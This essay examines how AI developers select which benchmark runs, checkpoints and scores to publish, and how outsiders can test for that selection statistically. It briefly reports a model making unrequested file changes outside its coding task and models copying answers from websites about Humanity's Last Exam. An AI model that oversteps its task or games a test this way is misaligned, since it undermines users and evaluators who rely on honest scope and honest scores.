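Anthropic's card describes one configuration that the company tried but left out of the results. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, a solution fails if it changes files outside the task. Fable 5.1 made more of these unrequested changes at high effort. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced them, but it published the score without that instruction because it wanted to keep to the official test. This choice probably lowered the score, but Anthropic didn't say by how much. It also described the instruction but didn't print its wording.

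It did choose among effort levels on the same benchmark. It quoted Fable 5.1's score at medium effort (63.6%) and Fable 5's at the second-highest of five levels (64.9%), instead of using maximum effort for both. Fable 5.1's score is the highest of its scores at the five levels, so it may include some luck. But a graph in the card shows the results across effort levels, so readers can compare the models at the level they intend to use.

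Anthropic also explains several changes to the tests. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild existing programs, it dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original programs did poorly on the hidden tests, and it removed a six-hour time limit. Both changes are reasonable, but it doesn't report a score for the full 200 tasks in its section on the benchmark, so readers can't check whether the changes affected Fable 5.1's 1.3-point lead over Fable 5. For CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, experts corrected 31 of the problem statements, and Anthropic renamed the result CritPT-Corrected to distinguish it from the public version.

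On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, Anthropic had another model search the transcripts for answers copied from websites about the test, and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. This kind of correction can only lower a score, unlike the repair to the answer parser in the earlier example. Anthropic also published the list of websites it had blocked.

The card is less informative about checkpoints. Anthropic states that all its capability scores come from the final snapshot, meaning the last saved version. It doesn't say in the introduction to the capability results whether that was simply the end of training or the best of several candidates compared on the same benchmarks. Releasing the best candidate could inflate the scores by a point or two, as in the SWE-bench example.

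Outside evaluators may also test a different version from the one customers get. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI systems can do AI research, published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) when the model was released in November. It had written the observations in September, about a snapshot it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. The observations are good evidence about that snapshot, but later training could have changed the results.

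### Benchmarks run but not reported

METR also gives the only large count of unpublished results in these documents. For its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks for that model and other Anthropic models. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card covers roughly three dozen benchmarks, and other chapters cover some more, such as hacking benchmarks.

The difference shows how much choice a developer can have over which results to publish. If Mythos 5.1 were exactly as good as its predecessor at everything, it would still score higher on about half of the 212 by luck, which is nearly three times as many as the chapter includes. The difference is not a count of suppressed results, though, because some of the 212 may be near-duplicates or tests that Anthropic ran only on older models, and many may be too dull or too easy to publish.

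However, the chapter offers some evidence against strong selection. In five of the summary table's 14 rows, another model scores higher than Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1. The table leaves out FrontierCode, where the new model scored below its predecessor, but it also leaves out CursorBench, a coding benchmark on which the new model set a record. This evidence is indirect, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the chapter how it chose the benchmarks.

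Some headline results are solved problems or proofs rather than benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions in its opening paragraphs two solved problems in black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in 30 hours. A correct solution remains correct however many other problems the model failed to solve, but a physicist deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know how many it failed.

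### Safety results

Anthropic tests its models' behaviour in simulated situations, using other models as investigators. For Mythos 5.1, it reports results with 95% confidence intervals from about 4,150 investigations per model, using the same scenarios as for Claude Opus 5. If the investigations were independent and a behaviour occurred in 1% of them on average, the lowest rate from ten reruns of that size would be only about a quarter of a percentage point below the average. Reusing the scenarios also stops Anthropic from choosing new ones that suit the new model.

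Anthropic had more freedom in how it interpreted a test of covert influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and partly because the targets were simulated, not human. The second reason would apply equally to a low score, so to judge the decision, readers would need to know whether Anthropic would also have called a low score inconclusive.

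Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the biological tests of the next model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz agrees that the results fall short of Anthropic's next risk threshold, but wants the company to say what result would have crossed it. Until it does, Anthropic can decide what a score means after seeing it, which is a forking path even if the company publishes every run. The sample is also small, so 13 out of 16 is consistent with a long-run share anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

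Developers sometimes signal in their wording that other results exist. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) presents results for "some of the internal safety evaluations". Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model matches or beats two earlier ones "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card", which doesn't cover any unreported evaluations. Neither phrase is evidence of anything improper, and the Opus 5.5 summary includes unflattering results, such as the lowest refusal rate of any model tested for malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents.

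A developer's choice of test items can favour a new model too. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to "challenging requests" taken from real use and from red teams. The comparison is fair if OpenAI collected these requests without regard to either model's responses, but if it collected ones that Sol had handled badly, an equally safe model with different weaknesses would probably do better on them. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so the improvement doesn't come just from refusing more requests.

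Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to specify which tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have guided the training, although OpenAI could still choose which of them to publish. It recorded the revision in a change log. By contrast, the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows a single date for each card, labelled as published or updated.

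### What the rules require

Existing rules mostly concern how developers run the evaluations they report. Developers can sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report with evaluation results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random samples make it harder to show only flattering examples, but they don't reveal evaluations left out of the report. The public may get only a summary, and the chapter covers serious risks, not the coding scores in an announcement.

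METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary company, meant to help developers write their own. Its headings on evaluation standards cover staff, resources, the choice of tests and rigour, but none mentions abandoned attempts. Under STREAM, a voluntary 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should explain what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. A developer could do all this for each published test without revealing how many others it ran.

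Authors who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist that includes questions about error bars and about whether the project used more computing power than the published experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed ones. The answer to the second question could show readers that there were other attempts, but not how many or what they found. Companies that announce a model on their own websites don't have to fill in the checklist.

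Even academic researchers often leave out basic statistics. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that present benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. That figure describes benchmark papers, not developers' system cards.

### Reasons for saying little

Developers have some good reasons for not publishing every attempt, including the expense of running long tests. FrontierSWE, another benchmark in Anthropic's card, has 34 tasks on which the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours. Five runs of each could take 3,400 hours of agent time, so demanding dozens of repeats would be unreasonable. The expense also makes it less likely that a developer has dozens of hidden attempts on such a test. But stating how many runs were made takes almost no effort. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists the number of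 items and repeats for each benchmark in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, such as 1,117 tasks with three repeats or 80 tasks with five.

Evaluators have stronger reasons to keep a test's content secret than to withhold the number of attempts. Published questions could leak into training data, and a successful jailbreak or a biological protocol could help someone do harm if published. A company may also want to protect prompts and tools that took months to develop. The number of prompts it tried reveals much less. Competitors could learn something about how the company trains its models from a count of checkpoints or private variants, but a rough figure would be enough for most readers.

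The hardest objection to reporting the total number of attempts is that many attempts are ordinary tuning. Engineers run a test to check that the software works, fix a crash and run it again. They also look for settings that suit the model, which customers can often use too. A raw total would mix broken runs and near-duplicates with real alternatives, and it would make a careful team that tests its software often look worse than a careless one. Developers are right to resist being judged by such a total, but they could still say which prompts, scaffolds and checkpoints they compared on the published benchmark, and whether they chose among them after seeing the scores.

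## Drawing a p-value plot from published AI scores

Developers rarely disclose how many attempts they made, but they publish many scores. Anyone can turn two scores into a p-value, and with enough p-values a reader could draw a plot like the ones Young and Kindzierski drew for air pollution. Interpreting it would be much harder, because AI scores violate most of the plot's assumptions.

### What the plot needs

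To test for selection, the plot needs one result from each of several independent studies of the same null hypothesis. It also needs p-values that spread evenly when that hypothesis is true, and enough of them to show how they are distributed.

The heart-attack studies at least addressed the same question, whereas AI developers make many different claims, such as that a new model beats its predecessor at coding or a rival at mathematics. Each claim has its own null hypothesis, and many of these are false because new models are usually better at something. A plot of such claims is closer to Schweder and Spjøtvoll's original use, where a bend only means that some of the differences are real.

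The results aren't independent either. Every developer that reports GPQA Diamond uses the same 198 questions, and several models are often compared with the same competing model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six possible comparisons was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

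A test on a small benchmark may have only a few possible p-values. Suppose that two models disagree on 6 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. An exact test based on those six problems can give only four p-values: 0.03, 0.22, 0.69 and 1. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that the p-curve doesn't strictly apply to tests like this.

On very large benchmarks, by contrast, even a small lead can have a p-value too close to zero to reveal selection. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) describes an attempt to draw a p-curve from studies with a median of 50,000 participants. Sixty-one of the p-values were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and about 175 more were below 0.001, so the curve could not show whether results had been selected. Similarly, on a benchmark the size of MMLU (14,042 questions), a two-point lead at 85% accuracy would have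 a p-value of only a few in a million whether the developer had made one attempt or thirty.

A reader would also struggle to collect enough p-values. Schweder and Spjøtvoll thought 15 could give a useful overview, but an announcement has only a few headline results, and pooling many announcements would mix even more hypotheses.

### From two accuracies to a p-value

Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference between two separately reported scores even if the developers used different questions. If a and b are the two accuracies, as fractions, and both tests have n questions, then

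z = (a − b)/√[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n],

and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 got 27.8% right and Yi-6B got 25.3%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference, a z of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.13.

This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, so an analyst can use a paired test, which also requires d, the fraction of questions that exactly one of the models got right.

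z = (a − b)/√[(d − (a − b)²)/n]

Mandujano Reyes's paired test has a standard error of 1.26 points and a p-value of 0.051, which imply that d is about 24%. If the models' successes had been unrelated, d would have been about 39%. The paired test gives a smaller p-value because the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out.

Readers of an announcement usually know a, b and n but not d. For these two models, d could be anywhere from 2.5%, if Mistral solved everything that Yi did, to 53%, if they never solved the same question. The paired p-value could be anything from less than one in a million to 0.19. Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score, gives 0.03. So the same two scores have a p-value of 0.13, 0.051 or 0.03, depending on the method, and only the method that gives 0.051 uses the models' actual answers. *evalci* (2026),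 a Python library for comparing language models, is designed for item-level results, which announcements rarely include.

Published error bars can also mislead. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for using confidence intervals that cover only the variation between runs, and the Llama 3 report for using unpaired intervals, which are wider than necessary. P-values calculated from the first would be too small and those from the second too large, so a plot that combined them could easily look like a mixture of real and absent effects.

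### Fifteen comparisons among six models

Mandujano Reyes published the paired p-value for each of the 15 possible pairs of six models. From smallest to largest, the values are <0.001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.009, 0.010, 0.051, 0.084, 0.111, 0.129, 0.209, 0.220, 0.241, 0.300, 0.602 and 0.921.

On a p-value plot, the first five points form a flat line and the rest rise to 0.92, with wide gaps near the top. Young and Kindzierski associate this hockey-stick shape with p-hacking. But no comparison is missing from the plot, and the simplest explanation is that some of the models are better than others. A test of the hypothesis that all six models are equally good gives a p-value of 0.0005.

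The 15 points also contain less information than they seem to, because the differences between five of the models and the sixth determine the other ten by subtraction. Three of the 15 comparisons pass a Bonferroni correction, but one of them narrowly fails under a different, equally defensible statistical model.

If an analyst compared only neighbouring models on a leaderboard, most of the points on the plot would lie far above the line expected by chance, because sorting the models puts near-equals next to each other. Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support, even before any allowance for selection. The median z was 0.17, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.87.

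### Epoch AI's check of eight scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, has collected more suitable data. It compared reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for eight models, each from a different developer. For all eight, the null hypothesis is that the reported score and Epoch AI's score differ only by chance. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a z-score, and from that a p-value. It found no significant differences and concluded that systematic overestimation is probably rare.

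The table lists the results in order of p-value. If there were no real differences, the eight p-values would on average be evenly spaced at 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 8/9. The gaps and the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's table, which does not include them.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | P-value | Evenly spaced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
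| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

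All eight points lie above the evenly spaced values. The plot rises fairly steadily, as Young and Kindzierski would expect if there were no effect, but it starts at 0.32 instead of near zero. With eight independent p-values, chance alone would put every point above the evenly spaced values one time in nine, and would leave no p-value below 0.31 about one time in 20. The reported scores therefore agree with Epoch AI's slightly more closely than chance would predict, which is the opposite of the pattern p-hacking would produce.

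### Why the agreement looks too good

The likely cause is that the standard error is too large. Epoch AI calculated it by Miller's method, which accounts for both which questions were drawn and how much scores vary between runs. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. If those questions are unusually easy for GPT-5, both of its scores are too high by the same amount, and the gap between them doesn't change. The test therefore allows for a source of error that can't affect the gap, which makes the p-values too large.

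Morey and Davis-Stober point out that p-values don't have to be evenly spread to be valid. They can also be larger on average than an even spread would give, which makes the test conservative. It then gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows, but misses more real differences.

By a rough calculation, most of GPT-5's standard error on GPQA Diamond is irrelevant here because it comes from the draw of questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark. It reports a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5, while the usual formula gives 2.6 for a single run. If the 2.2 comes from 16 runs, the difference implies that GPT-5's score varies by about 1.4 points from run to run. Averaged over 16 runs, that variation contributes only 2 or 3% of the variance behind the 2.2 points.

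The test would therefore probably miss a developer that reported its best run. If OpenAI had published the best of ten runs, GPT-5's score would have been about 2.1 points too high on average, but the gap had to reach 4.3 points to be significant. Across the eight models, the smallest significant gap ranged from 3.9 to 6.3 points.

A better test would use only the variation between runs, but it would also need the number of runs behind the developer's score. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in the developer's favour, 2.8 points. On the same assumption about Epoch AI's 16 runs, its p-value falls from 0.32 to about 0.15 if Meta ran the test once. If Meta also averaged 16 runs, the p-value falls below 0.001, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. The standard errors for Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are what the formula gives for a single run, so the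 variation between runs can't be estimated for those models.

### The direction of the gaps

The plot also does not show whether the reported score was higher or lower than Epoch AI's. Selection by developers should make the reported scores higher, and six of the eight are. The average gap is 0.7 points. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the eight reported scores would be higher 14% of the time. Epoch AI's analysis does not include this one-sided sign test or the other tests in this passage.

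Mistral, one of the two exceptions, is a poor guide to what developers do. It hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral, six of seven gaps favour the developer, the average gap is 1.1 points and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.06.

A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the gaps, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.15 with Mistral and 0.01 without it. The data are therefore either unremarkable or fairly strong evidence of a difference, depending on the test and on whether Mistral is excluded. There is a good reason to exclude it, but an analyst who thought of that reason only after seeing Mistral's −2.7 would be making a data-dependent choice, one of Gelman and Loken's "forking paths".

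Even if the average gap of about a point is real, developers could produce it without selecting lucky results. They know which settings suit their models, while an outsider has to work them out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes companies that host open models and cut off long responses, return empty ones or ignore the requested reasoning effort. Nearly all such faults lower a score. Epoch AI tries to remove these errors before it publishes results, but some could remain. Its scoring also penalises answers in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often didn't use the required format.

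### What a second run can reveal

Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The method used for the other eight models gives a p-value of about 0.001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't in the table because Epoch AI included only each developer's best model. Epoch AI attributes the 10-point gap to different settings, but couldn't identify which ones because people who report scores often don't publish the prompt and temperature.

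Whether a re-run can reveal selection depends on what the developer selected.

| What the developer did | Result of a re-run on the same questions |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the luckiest of several runs | The score falls, though one re-run may be too noisy to show it |
| Used a specially tuned prompt or a majority vote over many answers | The score falls if the re-run uses ordinary settings |
| Tested a version that customers can't use | The score falls if the public version is worse |
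| Released the checkpoint that did best on these questions | Luck from a single run disappears, but luck with these questions remains |
| Adjusted the training to raise the score on these questions | The score stays high |
| Trained on leaked questions | The score stays high |
| Announced only the benchmarks where the model did well | Each announced score stays the same |

In the last four cases, Epoch AI could match a developer's score exactly and the score could still make the model look better than it is. Its eight results are therefore good evidence against very large errors in the reported scores, but weak evidence about selection in general.

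Researchers disagree about how common tuning on the test set is. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) argued that most deep-learning research in effect uses the test set to choose between models. It cited an experiment in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a widely used image benchmark, and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 15%. A re-run on the original images could not have revealed this fall. The Kaggle study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues), which Recht co-wrote, interprets the same experiment as evidence against overfitting from reuse of the test set. It adds that new test sets make such overfitting hard to judge, because the new images may simply be harder.

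GPQA Diamond would also be a poor choice for repeating the check on current models. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. A perfect score would be only 3.7 points higher, so developers have little left to gain from selective reporting.

Benchmarks for agents leave more room, but scores on them also depend more on the set-up. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An outsider using a different scaffold from the developer's could easily get a tiny p-value even if nobody had reported results selectively.

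### Existing studies of machine-learning results

Nobody appears to have published a p-curve or p-value plot of the headline results in AI papers. But Gencoglu and colleagues have already compared "SotA-hacking", the pursuit of small improvements on the state of the art, to p-hacking.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) looked for selective reporting without p-value plots, by reviewing papers that use machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. According to a summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of the 82 articles claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the traditional method. A p-curve would not expose this problem, because a method that easily beats a weak baseline really is better than that baseline. Its p-values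 would be tiny, and the curve would suggest strong evidence.

Researchers can also look for bunching in the scores themselves. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUC values from medical abstracts. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Medical researchers often call models "good" or "excellent" once the AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. White and colleagues found too many values just above these thresholds and too few just below. They saw a similar pattern in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, so journals' preference for impressive results probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

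AI benchmarks have no fixed thresholds like these. The nearest equivalent is the previous record, which differs between benchmarks and changes over time. An analyst would have to subtract the record at the time from each new score and look for bunching just above zero. Even then, bunching could arise because developers rarely announce models that fall short of the record.

The Kaggle study is the closest existing work, and it includes p-value plots. Roelofs and colleagues had two accuracies for each submission, one on the public items and one on the private items used for the final ranking. Keeping the total number of mistakes fixed, they calculated how often randomly dividing the items into two parts would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Without overfitting, these p-values should be evenly spread.

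In the four accuracy-based competitions with the most submissions, most of the plots had too many small p-values. Small p-values were most common among the top 10% of submissions by public score and least common among teams' first submissions. Selection would produce this order, because teams had the least chance to adapt their first submissions to the public items.

Roelofs and colleagues nevertheless warn against reading too much into the plots. Many teams used the same software, so their models made similar mistakes and their p-values clustered. The tests were also so large that even trivial gaps between public and private scores were statistically significant. In a competition with 198,856 test items, the public scores of the top submissions were too high, but only by about one percentage point. Some of the smaller competitions had p-values that were spread almost evenly, which the researchers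 consider strong evidence that nobody had overfitted. They could check this because Kaggle had released the public and private scores of every submission, including the losing ones.

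## Judging a claim when the number of attempts is hidden

Kaggle is unusual in releasing its losing scores. Readers of an AI announcement don't get the losing scores and usually can't find out how many there were. But they can work out how many hidden attempts it would take for luck to become a plausible explanation of the claim. If it would take only three, the claim is weak unless the developer can show that it made fewer, but the true number hardly matters if it would take a thousand.

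### Rosenthal's file drawer

In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal (1979) applied this approach to whole fields of research. In the most pessimistic case, he wrote, journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers. Although nobody can count the unpublished studies, an analyst can calculate how many it would take to overturn the published evidence.

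To combine m published studies, the analyst adds up their z-scores and divides by √m. Rosenthal assumed that the hidden studies have an average z of zero, so including them increases the number of studies without changing the sum. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, the combined result stops being significant when the number of hidden studies exceeds

(sum of the published z-scores/1.645)² − m.

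This file-drawer number can be badly misleading. Suppose that researchers run 400 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, and that journals publish only the 20 with significant results in the predicted direction. Those 20 have an average z of about 2.06, so the formula gives 609 as the number of hidden studies needed to overturn the result. Only 380 are hidden, so the result looks safe even though the effect doesn't exist. The formula fails because it assumes that the hidden studies have an average z of zero, but removing the 20 highest z-scores leaves the other 380 with an average of −0.11. At that average, about 171 hidden studies are enough to overturn the result.

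Any calculation of this kind depends on assumptions about results that outsiders cannot see. For AI leaderboards, the main one is about how similar the hidden attempts are to each other.

### The best of k variants against a fixed rival

Yang and Chen adapt Rosenthal's idea to a company that tests k private variants of a model and publishes only the best one. A leaderboard lists that variant next to a rival's model, whose score is fixed. The null hypothesis is that none of the k variants is really better than the rival's model. An outsider can see the published lead and estimate its standard error, but can't see the other variants.

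The outsider doesn't know how good the other variants are either, so the test is built for the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. A worse variant would be less likely to produce a large lead by luck, and if any variant were better, the null hypothesis would be false. A threshold that limits false alarms to 5% in the worst case therefore keeps them at or below that rate in every other case.

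The threshold also depends on two correlations. One is the correlation between the scores of any two variants, ρw, and the other is the correlation between a variant and the rival, ρb. Together they determine the correlation between any two of the leads:

r = 1 − (1 − ρw)/(2(1 − ρb)).

If H is the luck that all the leads share, such as an unluckily low score for the rival, then

chance that the best lead exceeds z standard errors = 1 − average over H of Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))^k.

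For a given value of H, the remaining luck is independent between variants, so the kth power appears, as it does for independent attempts. The formula then averages over all possible values of H, assuming that H follows a bell curve. The threshold is the z at which this chance falls to 5%.

The table gives the threshold for 27 variants, the number that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, when ρb is 0.5.

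| Correlation between variants | Threshold for the lead, in standard errors | Independent attempts with the same threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |

For comparison, the Bonferroni threshold for 27 attempts is 2.90.

Real variants aren't all equally alike, so Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation between any two of them instead of the average. If 26 variants were nearly identical and one was very different, the average correlation would be high, but the different one would still give the company a second chance at a lucky score.

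### From a threshold to a sensitivity curve

Nobody outside the company knows k, the number of attempts, so Yang and Chen start from the published lead and calculate the largest k for which it would still pass. They repeat this for each correlation that the variants might have with one another, then plot the largest k against the correlation as a sensitivity curve.

The company that announced 75% against its rival's 70% led by 5 points, with a standard error of about 2, so z is 2.5. Wang's rule of thumb, that the lead has the same standard error as one model's score, implies that ρb is 0.5. Interpolating between Yang and Chen's published thresholds gives a rough curve for this claim.

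| Lowest correlation between attempts | Attempts the claim can withstand |
| --- | --- |
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 8 |
| 0.5 | About 12 |
| 0.7 | About 21 |
| 0.9 | More than 100 |

Because the company tried twenty prompts, its claim to be ahead holds up only if the scores from any two of them have a correlation of about 0.7 or more. The company could check this from its own results, but an outsider can't.

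The Bonferroni row is the easiest to calculate because it requires only the one-sided p-value of the lead. Dividing 0.05 by that p-value gives the number of attempts the claim can withstand, however correlated the attempts were. A lead of 2 standard errors can withstand 2 attempts, a lead of 3 can withstand 37, and a lead of 4 more than 1,500. For leads above about 4 standard errors, the reader rarely needs to know how correlated the attempts were.

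### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied their method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, since closed, of open models by average accuracy on six benchmarks. The data cover 395 models and 28,659 test items, with each model's result on every item, so they could properly estimate the standard errors and the correlations with rivals.

The audit tested 394 claims that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different organisation, and only three passed an ordinary one-sided test. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% of the leads were below 0.78. The other 391 claims would be unsupported even if every organisation had made only one attempt, so hidden selection doesn't matter for them. But the audit compares only neighbours in the ranking, so it is not evidence that models fifty places apart are equally good.

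The three claims that passed were for the top three models. The third-placed model's lead was 1.81 standard errors, too small to pass if there were even three attempts. The second-placed model's lead was 3.26 standard errors, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 27 attempts. Yang and Chen's own method couldn't assess that claim under their usual assumptions, because the model was so similar to its rival (ρb = 0.87) that the formula works only if the hidden variants have correlations of at least 0.75.

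The top model's claim is the clearest example of how much can depend on hidden attempts. The model led by about one percentage point, or 2.61 standard errors. The table shows how many variants could have been tried before that lead stopped being convincing.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Basic analysis | Fuller analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
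| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The standard error and the correlation with the rival are both estimated from the published model's results, and that model may have won partly because of errors in those estimates. The basic analysis treats both values as known, while the fuller analysis uses pessimistic values for them. For the claim to withstand 27 variants, the correlation must be at least 0.69 in the basic analysis and 0.85 in the fuller one.

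Public models give some idea of whether a correlation of 0.85 is realistic. Yang and Chen found 12 families of related models on the leaderboard, such as several versions of the same base model from one organisation. The lowest correlation within each family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, so none of the families would have been similar enough. But a company's private variants could be more alike than models considered worth publishing separately.

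The number of attempts is just as uncertain. The leaderboard's records list 10,019 public submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3% of the organisations submitted at least 27 models. These counts don't show how many private variants each submission was chosen from. With a correlation of 0.56, the top claim survives every version of the analysis if there were five variants and fails every version if there were twenty, and few readers could say which number is closer to the truth.

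On the second version of the leaderboard, the model in fourth place led its rival by 3.01 standard errors. This claim still holds with 27 variants in every version of the analysis that Yang and Chen report for it. It also passes a Bonferroni correction, which requires no assumption about correlation, for up to 38 attempts, compared with 11 for the claim at 2.61 standard errors. An extra 0.4 standard errors therefore more than triples the number of attempts the correction allows.

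### Three correlations for one family

A developer willing to publish the correlation between its variants would first have to decide how to measure it. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The typical correlation between variants was about 0.90, 0.46 or 0.92, depending on how they measured it.

The simplest method pools all 15,361 questions and measures how often two variants are both right or both wrong on a question, which gives about 0.90. MMLU supplies 91% of the questions, and the variants mostly agree on them, so it largely determines the result.

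But the score in this test averages the two accuracies with equal weight. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so its accuracy is much noisier than MMLU's and accounts for about 91% of the variance in the average. The correlation between variants is about 0.40 on GSM8K, compared with 0.94 on MMLU, so the correlation between their average scores is only 0.46. This last figure is the relevant one for selection, because a company that picks the variant with the highest average is mostly picking the one that was luckiest on GSM8K.

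The correlation of 0.46 assumes that fresh data would be new questions on MMLU's 57 subjects. Yang and Chen also treated the subjects as a random draw, so that a fresh test might have more law and less chemistry. All five variants come from the same base model and tend to be strong in the same subjects, so changing the subjects raises or lowers their scores together. Under this assumption, MMLU contributes 87% of the variance and the correlation rises to 0.92.

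A higher correlation within a family doesn't necessarily help a claim, because variants that resemble each other more may also resemble the rival more. For the leaderboard's top model, treating subjects as random raises the correlation with the rival from 0.57 to 0.76. For the claim to withstand 27 variants in the basic analysis, their correlation with each other would then have to be at least 0.86 instead of 0.69.

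The correlation also depends on how the variants were made. Yang and Chen trained 20 variants of each of three larger models on different mixtures of example conversations, and the typical correlation between average scores was 0.52 to 0.58. When they instead trained ten variants on judgements of which of two answers was better, the correlation was 0.81, because this kind of training changed the model less. They did not measure the correlation between different prompts for one model, so these figures are only a loose guide when a developer has searched over prompts.

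Yang and Chen checked their thresholds on families where they could see every variant. They adjusted the data so that no variant was really better than the rival, redrew the questions 100,000 times, and picked the winner each time. In all 12 public families, large leads were no more common than the formula predicted. Of 18 similar checks on models they had trained themselves, one clearly failed. In that check, 18.9% of leads exceeded 1.5 standard errors, while the formula predicted at most 18.5%, an error so small that it would rarely change a conclusion.

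### What a pass or a failure means

When a claim fails, Yang and Chen write only that the lead is too small to support it under the stated assumptions. They never label a claim as refuted, and some of the models behind the 391 unsupported claims may be slightly better than their neighbours. A failed claim is also not proof that the company selected its result.

A claim that passes is evidence that at least one of the company's variants, though not necessarily the published one, beats the rival on this kind of question. But if the standard error is correct, the same threshold also ensures that a published model that isn't better than the rival has at most a 5% chance of passing. The test doesn't protect against leaked questions, which can produce a lead large enough to pass the test whatever the number of attempts. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the company chose the rival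 and benchmark after seeing the results.

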